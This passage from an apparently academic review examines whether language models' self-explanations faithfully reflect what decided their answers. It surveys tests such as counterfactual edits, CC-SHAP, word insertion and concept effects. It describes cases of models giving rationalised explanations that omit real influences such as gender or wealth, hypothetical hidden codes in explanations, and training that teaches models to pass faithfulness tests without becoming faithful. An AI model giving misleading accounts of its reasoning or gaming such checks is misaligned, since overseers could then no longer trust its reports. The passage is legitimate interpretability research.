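Sometimes a model borrows an explanation that describes something it could not have done. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model reported that it had read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data. A claim to have carried a 1 when adding two numbers is harder to recognize as borrowed, because a model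 could have done that.

General knowledge can also produce accurate reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome, not Paris. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's internal activity favoured each city, sorted the results into three categories, and asked the model to predict the category. On one version of the task, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples and the model had 30. Still, the classifier's result shows that the question alone is enough to predict something about the model's internal state, so a correct prediction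 doesn't show that the model consulted that state.

The remaining possibility is that the factor that decided the answer also causes the explanation. If the expert's choice led the model to answer B, and that influence later leads it to write "because the expert chose it", the explanation records its own cause, as a seismograph does. A post-hoc explanation can be more than a good guess only if it is produced this way.

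### Grounding

An explanation can often be right by luck. Suppose a model answers "Mercury" because of the planet's distance from the Sun in 95% of cases and because of an expert in the other 5%. If its explanation always cites the distance, the explanation is accurate 95% of the time. But because it never changes, it couldn't help anyone find the cases in which the expert determined the answer.

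*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a requirement that a shared cause alone does not meet. A model's report on its internal state counts as introspective only if it is accurate and grounded, meaning that the description causally depends on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have been correspondingly different. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

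Grounding alone is too easy to satisfy when the report is an explanation of an answer. If the reason had been different, the answer might have been different too, and an explanation based only on the answer would have changed with it. Lindsey rules this out with a further requirement, internality, under which the state must not influence the report through text the model has already produced. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria and meets this requirement by changing the model's internal activity, leaving the visible prompt unchanged, and scoring only the first token of the reply.

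Comșa and Shanahan are more permissive. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words and that it cannot access directly. In one run at a low temperature, the model correctly estimated that the temperature was low and gave as its reason that its recent replies had been consistent and unsurprising. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting influenced the replies and the replies influenced the report.

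Lindsey's internality requirement is stricter than necessary for faithfulness. A chain of thought is also text the model has produced, and a later summary that draws on it can be faithful if the chain of thought contained the deciding factor. The requirement should exclude only explanations that the model infers from its answer alone.

A faithful explanation also doesn't require the model to represent its own states as states. Lindsey sets this as a further condition for introspection, as do Singh and colleagues, who imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be reliable without any self-monitoring in their sense. That matters for whether the model introspects, but a report can be informative without self-representation, as a seismograph's readings are.

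### Holding the answer fixed

These considerations give a criterion. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two values of the deciding factor $R$, for example "the expert's choice decided" and "the distance from the Sun decided", and let $a$ be the answer, here B. A post-hoc explanation draws on the deciding factor, and not just on the answer, only if

$$P(E \mid do(R=r),\, do(A=a)) \neq P(E \mid do(R=r'),\, do(A=a)).$$

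The inequality requires that if an experimenter changes the reason and keeps the answer the same, what the explanation states about the reason must change. If it doesn't, the answer screens off the explanation from the reason. Even a small difference satisfies the inequality, so the size of the difference matters too.

If the test didn't hold the answer fixed with $do(A=a)$, almost any explanation would pass. When the expert recommends Mars instead of Mercury, a model that follows the expert answers Mars and then gives a reason for Mars. Its explanation changes with the expert's recommendation, but only because its answer changed.

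The experimenter has to set the model's answer, usually by writing it where the model's own answer would go, and then ask for an explanation. Collecting cases in which the model happened to answer B isn't enough, because with no expert in the prompt, a model may choose a wrong option mostly on hard questions. Its explanations of hard questions might be vaguer whatever decided the answer, so a difference from the expert cases could be due to difficulty rather than to what decided the answer.

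In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the answer stays at the same wrong option throughout, and only the option that the expert recommends changes. But if the answer stays at B and the expert now recommends C, the expert also disagrees with the answer. Any change in the explanation might then be due to the disagreement rather than to the recommendation itself. Eftekharizadeh therefore doesn't claim that any effect is specific to which option the expert named.

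When an experimenter sets the answer, the model also hasn't chosen it. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter wrote the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with a pattern of internal activity associated with bread added at a point before the word, and the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account changed with the earlier state while the word stayed the same, so the account drew on that state. But the claim to have intended the word was false, because the experimenter had written it both times. An explanation can therefore satisfy the inequality and still be wrong about what produced the answer.

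### Present or decisive

A cue in the prompt raises another problem, because the model can read it again while writing the explanation. Suppose a model cites the expert as its reason whenever the prompt contains one. Its explanations change when someone deletes the expert, even with the answer held fixed, but they reveal only what was in the prompt. To expose this habit, one needs cases in which the expert was present but made no difference, such as a model that would have answered B anyway. The table gives made-up rates at which three models cite the expert as their reason for answering B:

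| How the model explains | Expert decided | Expert present but made no difference | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works back from the answer | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Repeats any advice in the prompt | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| Draws on what decided the answer | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Someone who compared only the "Expert decided" and "No expert" columns would find no difference between the model that repeats advice and the model that draws on the deciding factor.

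Under the if-and-only-if rule in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, an explanation should mention an addition to the question if the addition changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" makes the model say instead that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether the addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the addition scores zero.

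How an explanation mentions a factor also matters. Eftekharizadeh found that 3.12% of Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the expert on questions where the model had followed the expert, compared with 16.70% where it had resisted. Eftekharizadeh interprets the second figure as explanations expressing disagreement with the expert, but does not explain why the two smaller models showed no such pattern. If this interpretation is right, those mentions are reasonable, but counting every mention as an admission of influence would wrongly suggest that the expert had more influence where the model had resisted.

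### Describing the factor correctly

The hidden codes that worry Siegel and colleagues could satisfy the criterion. Suppose a model writes "Mercury is closest to the Sun" whenever the expert decided its answer, and "Mercury gets the most sunlight" whenever its own reasoning did. With the answer fixed at B, the explanation's wording depends perfectly on the deciding factor, but an ordinary reader would never learn about the expert. The explanation must therefore also correctly identify the deciding factor in ordinary English.

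In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does, just as a nickname can pick out a person without being true of them.

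Models' reports about themselves can fail in the same way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether two models could detect a concept that researchers had injected into their internal activity. The models often detected the injection and never reported one in 80 control trials, so their reports depended on what had happened inside them. But they often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

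The models may not even be detecting that something was injected. Singh and colleagues point out that in the original version of this test, the trials with an injection were also the only ones in which the model's state was unusual. They added trials in which they injected nothing but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two cases apart. Their reports seem to have depended on whether something was unusual, but not on what it was. Similarly, an explanation might become more hesitant whenever an outside influence had decided the answer, without ever identifying the influence.

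### Must the explanation help to cause the answer?

Some researchers would reject post-hoc explanations however well they track the deciding factor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require conclusions to depend causally on the reasons given for them. Their test is to replace a statement in the argument with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. They give post-hoc rationalisation as an example of a justification that can be sound but unrelated to the real reasons.

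There is a good practical case for this view. If the answer depends on the text, a supervisor who reads the text early enough can step in before the model acts, and may be able to correct the answer by correcting a mistake in the text. The supervisor can do neither with a report written afterwards, even an accurate one.

But taken literally, the test rejects every post-hoc explanation, even an accurate one like "I chose B because the expert did". It makes more sense to test the reason rather than the sentence that reports it. Removing the expert from the prompt changes the answer back to D, so the stated reason is causally relevant even though the sentence stating it is not. Applied this way, the test still excludes the rationalisations that worry Barez and colleagues.

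Their definition of faithfulness also requires the reasoning to be procedurally correct. An accurate report of a bad reason would therefore be unfaithful, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg separate the question of whether a report is accurate from whether the reasoning is correct.

A place on the causal path doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. The paper therefore argues against judging faithfulness mainly by whether a model mentions a hint, since text that omits it can still have helped produce the answer. That is a fair point about causal faithfulness, but helping to produce the answer doesn't make the text a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues ask for explanations that disclose all the relevant causes, though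 they don't require a step-by-step match with the internal computation.

### Is it enough to predict the model?

The predictive standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is weaker than the criterion above. It is attractive because prediction is much of what people want from an explanation, and anyone can test it without access to the model's internals. Because any plausible explanation might help an observer, the paper also compares models' own explanations with ones other models wrote for the same answers.

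The addition case shows why prediction can be an inadequate test of an explanation. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude carries the 1 will still correctly predict its answer to every sum that it gets right. Šekrst and Geld describe the same weakness in an older technique, in which researchers label parts of a network and check how well each label predicts when that part becomes active. A label can predict well because it describes something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger, and then fail when the data change.

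How much the two standards differ depends on what the observer has to predict. The Mercury explanation misleads an observer when the prompt no longer includes the expert. But if the expert recommends Mercury in every case, an observer who believes that explanation will predict as well as one who knows about the expert, although only the second knows why the model answers as it does.

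## How much does passing a consistency test tell us?

Researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is faithful, so they test whether it is consistent with the answer in some way and tend to treat a pass as evidence that it is faithful. How strong that evidence is depends on how often an unfaithful explanation would also pass.

Suppose faithful explanations agree with their answers 98% of the time and unfaithful ones 90% of the time. Let $F$ mean that an explanation is faithful and $G$ that it agrees with the answer. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of faithfulness after we see agreement:

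$$\frac{P(F \mid G)}{P(\neg F \mid G)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)} \times \frac{P(G \mid F)}{P(G \mid \neg F)}.$$

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. Here it is $0.98/0.90$, or about 1.09, so agreement raises a 50% prior only to 52%. For disagreement the ratio is $0.02/0.10 = 0.2$, which lowers the same prior to 17%, so it takes about nineteen agreements to offset one disagreement.

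Many agreements can together provide strong evidence of faithfulness, even if each provides only a little. If a model's explanations were either all faithful or all unfaithful, and the tests were independent, 35 agreements in a row would raise the probability that the explanations are faithful from 50% to 95%. But some unfaithful models may produce an explanation that fits their answer every time, and no number of agreements would rule those models out.

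Agreement could even be evidence against faithfulness. Suppose a model that composes a reason to fit its answer agrees with itself 99% of the time, while a model that reports its real reasoning does so 95% of the time because it sometimes makes a mistake in going from its reasoning to its answer. If we began with a 50% probability that the explanation was faithful, agreement would lower it to 49% and disagreement would raise it to 83%. These figures are invented, and for most questions nobody knows the real ones, since measuring them would require explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

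### When disagreement misleads

Suppose a model plans to pick the planet nearest the Sun, correctly identifies Mercury, and then writes the letter for Mars by mistake. If it explains that it chose the planet nearest the Sun, the explanation fails a simple agreement check because it doesn't support the answer. The explanation isn't perfectly faithful, since it omits the mistake, but it describes the plan correctly. An invented reason for choosing Mars would have passed the check despite containing nothing true about the decision.

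A test can also find a disagreement that has little to do with the explanation. Many tests edit the prompt and compare the new answer with the old one. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different outputs to identical prompts, that deleting a comma can change a prediction, and that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer. Researchers need to know how often the answer changes when they repeat the prompt or make a trivial edit before they treat an explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the edit being tested.

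Parcalabescu and Frank add that an inserted word may shift the model's focus to another part of the input, which then determines the answer. They also argue that we shouldn't expect a model to mention a cue it didn't recognise. That may excuse the omission, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. If the expert's choice changed the answer, a reader needs to know that, whether or not the model could have reported it.

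### Keeping the story straight

Existing consistency tests give the model specially designed inputs and compare its outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection to relying on a pass is that quite different internal processes can produce matching outputs. The parts of the network that produce the answer might not even share parameters with the parts that produce the explanation. Conversely, a model could use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

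On this view, passing a consistency test shows only that the model "keeps its story straight". Parcalabescu and Frank compare such tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may stay consistent for hours before one question exposes a contradiction, so any pass is provisional. They would prefer a test more like a lie detector, which measures signs that are harder to suppress, such as blood pressure.

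To support the argument, they ran the main existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results differed widely from test to test. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others.

The range for Llama 2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 65% came from a test of post-hoc explanations and the 1% from a test of chains of thought, which are different texts. Tests that examine different aspects of faithfulness can also disagree and still be useful. GPT-2's scores are a more serious problem because they give no information about its explanations. The model barely reacts to edits, so it always passes tests that reward an unchanged answer and always fails tests that reward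 a changed one.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, the comparison of Shapley values, is called CC-SHAP. It doesn't require specially edited questions, and it has four steps.

1. Compute each input token's contribution to the answer. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives to its answer when it sees only the tokens in a set $S$. With $n$ input tokens, the Shapley value of token $j$ is its average effect over all the sets that it could join:

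$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The number of sets doubles with every extra token, so in practice the method samples about twice as many sets as there are tokens.

2. Divide each value by the total size of all of them, $r_j = \phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$. This turns the values into shares, which are negative for tokens that made the answer less likely.

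3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, then average the shares, so that each input token has one share for the whole explanation.

4. Compare the two lists of shares by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and $-1$ when they are opposite.

Suppose the planet prompt has just three parts, with the made-up shares below:

| | Question | Options | Expert's choice | Similarity to the answer |
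|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "B" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | |
| Explanation that the expert's choice barely affects | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Explanation that the expert's choice strongly affects | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |

The last row fits an explanation that says "because an expert chose it", but it fits the sentence about Mercury and the Sun equally well if the expert's choice prompted that sentence, because CC-SHAP doesn't measure what an explanation means.

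Some overlap would arise even without any particular connection between answer and explanation, because the model processes the same prompt in both cases and a word like "planet" will affect almost anything it writes about the question. The measure also compares only the tokens of the original question. A post-hoc explanation might depend mostly on the answer the model has just given and still score well, if the question's small remaining influence were divided among its tokens in about the same proportions as for the answer.

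Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, though one that comes a step closer to the model's workings. In their experiments, average scores were low, never above 0.35 for any model and task. The chat-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models generally scored higher than their untuned versions, but there was no clear trend with model size.

### What an edit to the input reveals

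Siegel and colleagues defend tests that edit the input. They argue that if an edit changes the model's output probabilities, the model's reasoning depends, in that context, on what we edited, and we can check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. They also doubt that looking inside the model is automatically safer. One well-known method used internal activity to detect when a model gave an answer that it represented internally as false, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features instead.

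Their own test develops one that Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023. In the original, experimenters insert a word into a question. If the model's answer changes and its new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues object that this treats influence as all or nothing. A word that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't. They instead measure the total shift in the probabilities $P$ before and $Q$ after the insertion:

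$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

A model's score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, four horses pull a carriage, and Llama 2 70B judges the statement that the horses are scrawny. It gives "neutral" a probability of 75%. With "joyous" added to describe the horses, it gives "contradiction" a probability of 94%, a shift of 0.70, and explains that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny.

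How faithful explanations appear depends heavily on the score used. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the original test classified only 24% of Llama 2 70B's post-hoc explanations as unfaithful, the lowest rate of the three datasets. But the correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they usually mentioned the inserted word whether or not it had mattered.

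The reply is right that these tests do more than compare texts. If changing a word changes the model's answer, that word is part of what caused the answer, and an explanation that omits it is missing part of the cause. So once researchers have ruled out noise, a failed test is evidence that the model's explanation is unfaithful, not just that its outputs are inconsistent.

Parcalabescu and Frank are right that a model can pass the test even if none of its explanations draw on what happened during the decision. The correlation will be positive if relevant words tend both to affect answers and to appear in explanations. "Joyous", for example, has an obvious bearing on whether horses are scrawny, so it could influence the answer and, separately, be the sort of word that any explanation would use. In another example, the word "shaky" before "man wearing blue" barely affected the model's answer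 about whether the man was wearing something, and the explanation left it out. Someone who had never seen the model's probabilities might have guessed both results.

### Longer explanations mention more

*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, a later study by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. They tested 62 models, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. They treat the explanation as a detector of influential words. Its true positive rate is how often it mentions words that changed the answer, and its false positive rate is how often it mentions words that didn't.

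Atanasova's test looks only at the true positive rate, which a model can raise just by writing more. The table gives made-up rates for two styles of explanation, and assumes that 5% of inserted words change the answer:

| Style | Mentions words that changed the answer | Mentions words that didn't | Chance that a mentioned word changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Long | 90% | 75% | 6% |

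The long explanations do three times as well as the short ones on Atanasova's test, but a mention in a long explanation is weaker evidence that the thing mentioned affected the answer. The likelihood ratio for a mention is 1.2 in the long explanations and 3 in the short ones.

Length had this effect in the real data too. Half the models were trained only to continue text, and they imitated example explanations written by people. The other half were also trained to follow instructions, and they wrote explanations in their own style. The text-only models mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds than the instruction-trained models on two datasets, where the human examples were short, and more of both kinds on ECQA, where the examples were long. Length therefore explained much of the apparent difference in faithfulness between the two groups. Across all the settings, Atanasova's test accounted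 for only 6% of the variation in the correlational score, while a simpler correlation that records only whether the answer changed accounted for 92%.

Within a family, larger models generally mentioned influential words more often and other words less often. Longer explanations alone can't produce both changes. Siegel and colleagues still interpret this result cautiously. Models that imitated human explanations often did about as well as instruction-following models of the same size. If a task has one natural solution, a capable model will use it, and a model that has learned to write plausible explanations will describe it without drawing on the decision at all. The natural solution would then be a shared cause of the answer and the explanation, and the explanation would be accurate only as long as the model kept solving the task that way.

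They suggest testing this with ambiguous tasks that have several plausible routes to an answer. Their word-insertion tests can also wrongly classify a reason as unimportant. If the question already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting a second one may change nothing, even if the model used the second reason.

### From words to concepts

Explanations usually refer to ideas such as a candidate's experience, not to individual words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore compare two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect of a concept $K$ is how much the model's answers change, on average, when its value $k$ changes to some alternative $k'$ and everything else stays the same:

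$$\mathrm{CE}(x,K) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(A \mid x_{k \to k'}) \,\|\, P(A \mid x)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of alternatives, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, with 0 for identical ones. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and altered questions, that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts.

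In their opening example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70%. The explanations often discussed age and skills but never mentioned gender.

For the main experiments, GPT-4o listed the concepts, wrote the altered questions and judged which concepts the explanations presented as influential. A statistical model then pooled information across questions, because each one has only a few concepts. The results, with 90% credible intervals, were:

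| Model | Questions that invite social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap heavily, partly because each column is based on only 30 questions, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The omissions in the explanations are more informative than the ranking. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as their reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. That detail had evidently contributed to their refusal to choose, perhaps because of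 safety training, but their explanations omitted this.

In a medical case about a teenager who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

If the expert's choice was on the list of concepts, the measure would catch the Mercury explanation, because that choice has a large effect and the explanation never mentions it. But a model can score high even when its explanations leave out something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question. The men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 on its answers and appeared in all its explanations, while their wealth had an effect of 0.28 and appeared in 2%. The correlation stayed high because the explanations also rarely mentioned the one remaining concept, the event the men had signed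 up for, which had almost no effect.

Because the measure uses rates, it also can't show whether an individual explanation is faithful. A model that mentioned gender in a random half of its explanations would get the same score as one that mentioned it in exactly the half where gender decided the answer.

### Does the explanation favour the answer?

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) measures how strongly an explanation supports its answer over the alternative, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by agreement. Zhao and Daumé asked models whether hotel and product reviews were truthful or fake, and sometimes a model's reason fit either answer. GPT-4 gave "a lot of positive language" as a sign that a review was real and, when asked to explain the opposite verdict, as a sign that it was fake.

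Their score for an explanation $e$ of an answer $a$ is the change in the model's log-odds for $a$ when it reads $e$ along with the question $x$:

$$W(e) = \log\frac{P(a \mid x, e)}{P(\neg a \mid x, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(\neg a \mid x)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but it measures evidence about whether the review is truthful or fake, not whether the explanation is faithful.

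The score was below zero for 61.7% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4% from Llama 2 and 85.6% from Mistral. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and conclude that they must be unfaithful, because a faithful explanation can't support both an answer and its opposite.

That goes too far. If a model gives its answer a probability of 80% before reading an explanation and 60% afterwards, the score is about $-1$, though the model still favours the answer. An accurate explanation may also point to evidence in the review that the model has already used, so reading it needn't raise the probability. The models had received extra training to classify reviews without an explanation in the prompt, so some negative scores may just reflect an unfamiliar format. Still, the figures show that models often don't become more confident in an answer after reading their own seemingly supportive explanation.

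### Training for agreement

Developers who want agreement can train for it. Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by score, and trained the models to prefer top-ranked explanations to bottom-ranked ones. Average scores rose by 43% to 292%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score is a logarithm and can be negative. The 43% is Mistral's rise from $-6.5$ to $-3.7$ on product reviews, so even after training, its average explanation still counted against its answer. The 292% is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1 on hotel reviews.

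In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a measure modelled on CC-SHAP. They collected 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers from two Llama models, and compared how the input words ranked in importance for the answer and for the explanation. Scores varied greatly between explanations of the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, which fits the idea that faithfulness is separate from correctness.

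Training on the best and worst explanations raised the scores, and the gains carried over to other datasets but not from one method of measuring word importance to another. One method measures what changes when words are hidden, and the other follows gradients through the network. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. The models may also have learned to write text that suits a particular measure. If training had made the explanations draw more on the decision itself, we would expect at least some improvement on both measures.

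Training can therefore raise agreement while making it weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose faithful explanations pass a test 98% of the time and unfaithful ones 60%, so that a pass raises a 50% prior that an explanation is faithful to 62%. Now suppose training leaves the model's answers unchanged but teaches it to make its unfaithful explanations pass 97% of the time. More explanations pass than before, but a pass now leaves the prior at about 50%. Choosing the best of 80 explanations for the same answer and showing only that one has the same effect without training.

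Training might instead replace unfaithful explanations with faithful ones. We should then trust the model more, but we can't confirm the change with the test it trained on, because a model that had only learned to pass would produce the same result. As Sun notes, improving a proxy score doesn't guarantee a closer match with the model's internal computation. Evidence has to come from a test that played no part in the training. Admoni and colleagues had such a test in the second measure of word importance, and the gains didn't appear there. Zhao and Daumé had more success. Their trained explanations helped other models learn to predict the original model's answers, by 1.5 to 9.7 points more than the untrained ones did.

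### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

One might hope to settle these disputes by finding the most accurate test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that accuracy isn't the only problem. Their result concerns explanations that give each input feature a number for its importance, or that pick out the most important features. They consider three common criteria:

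- Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the importance numbers to predict how the model's score will change after small changes to the input. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

The proof is a single example. A model has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Features also interact: features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, for instance, while features 2 and 3 alone give 7. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and the two most important ones count as selected:

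| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Selected | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Every relevant score is known, so neither noise nor ignorance of the model explains the disagreement.

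Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ because the explanations are ambiguous. Selecting features 2 and 3 could mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Whoever uses the explanation has to decide which meaning matters and choose a criterion that tests it.

The proof doesn't cover explanations written in ordinary language, but these can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the planet prompt includes the choices of two experts, both of whom chose Mercury, and either choice would have been enough to switch the model to B. If we remove one expert's choice, the model still answers B because of the other. Neither choice mattered by a test of dependence, but each did by a test of sufficiency. The explanation "I chose B because the first expert did" therefore fails one test and passes the other, and the word "because" doesn't determine which test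 is right.

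## When the explanation comes first, does the answer depend on it?

To test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought, researchers can edit the chain of thought, keep the prompt the same and see whether the answer changes. But a model may treat edited text differently from text it wrote itself.

### Wrong digits in the working

In the experiments described earlier, Bao and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought by replacing its numbers with random ones or, in logic problems, by negating the last third of the statements. For some tasks they also supplied a correct chain of thought. They sorted the combinations of model and task into four types, by whether changes to the chain of thought and to the instructions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy:

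| Type | Changing the chain of thought | Changing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | effect | no effect |
| Common cause | no effect | effect |
| Full connection | effect | effect |
| Isolation | no effect | no effect |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions and on the word problems in GSM8K shows how different two tasks can be for one model:

| | Addition | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own chain of thought | 78.2% | 74.2% |
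| Random numbers in the chain of thought | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| A correct chain of thought | 76.8% | 100% |
| Own chain of thought, wrong answer suggested in the instructions | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On GSM8K, the model's answer followed the explanation, whether it was right or wrong, and the suggestion had no real effect. Bao and colleagues classify this as a causal chain. On addition, the random numbers made almost no difference but the suggestion greatly reduced accuracy, so they classify it as a common cause.

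A correct chain of thought didn't help GPT-3.5, which still got 23% of the sums wrong when given a correct calculation. If the model normally relied on its chain of thought, the correct calculation should have helped. This makes it less likely that the model looked independent of the text only because it detected the wrong digits and redid the sum.

### What a significance test can hide

Fu and colleagues extended the classification to reasoning models, testing five of them and five ordinary models on six tasks each. They found a causal chain in 63% of cases for the reasoning models and 30% for the ordinary ones. Among the reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 each had a causal chain on five of the six tasks, while three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had one on only three each. They attribute the higher rates to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a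 program can check. Other kinds of training seem to have the opposite effect. In Mistral 7B, the average effect of changing the chain of thought fell from 20 percentage points to 18 after training to follow instructions, and to 14 after training on human preferences.

The labels themselves are less informative than they look. For DeepSeek-R1, two of them were:

| Task | Correct answers lost when the steps are altered | Correct answers lost when the instructions suggest a wrong answer | Label |
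|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 72.1% | 1.8% | Full connection |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 8.3% | 0% | Causal chain |

The model's answers depended far more on the written steps in the addition task than in LogiQA, where the model kept over nine tenths of its accuracy with altered steps. Yet only LogiQA gets the label that Fu and colleagues consider ideal, because the 1.8% loss on addition was statistically significant.

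Sample size also affects whether a loss counts as an effect. FOLIO, another logic task, had only 204 questions, compared with LogiQA's 600. GPT-4 lost 7.1% of its correct answers on FOLIO when its chain of thought was wrong, but this counts as no effect. In the most extreme case, the untuned Mistral model lost all its correct answers on addition when a wrong answer was suggested. It had got so few right that the loss wasn't significant, so the result is labelled "isolation".

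The significance test, McNemar's, compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. It ignores changes from one wrong option to another, and equal numbers of changes in the two directions cancel out, so a result of "no effect" is possible even when many answers changed.

Fu and colleagues also altered a reasoning model's long trace separately from the shorter steps in its reply. When they altered the trace, DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 1.9% of its correct answers. But they left the steps in the reply unchanged, and the trace may have determined those steps. So the trace had little influence on the answer, except possibly through the steps.

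### A fixed rule from text to answer

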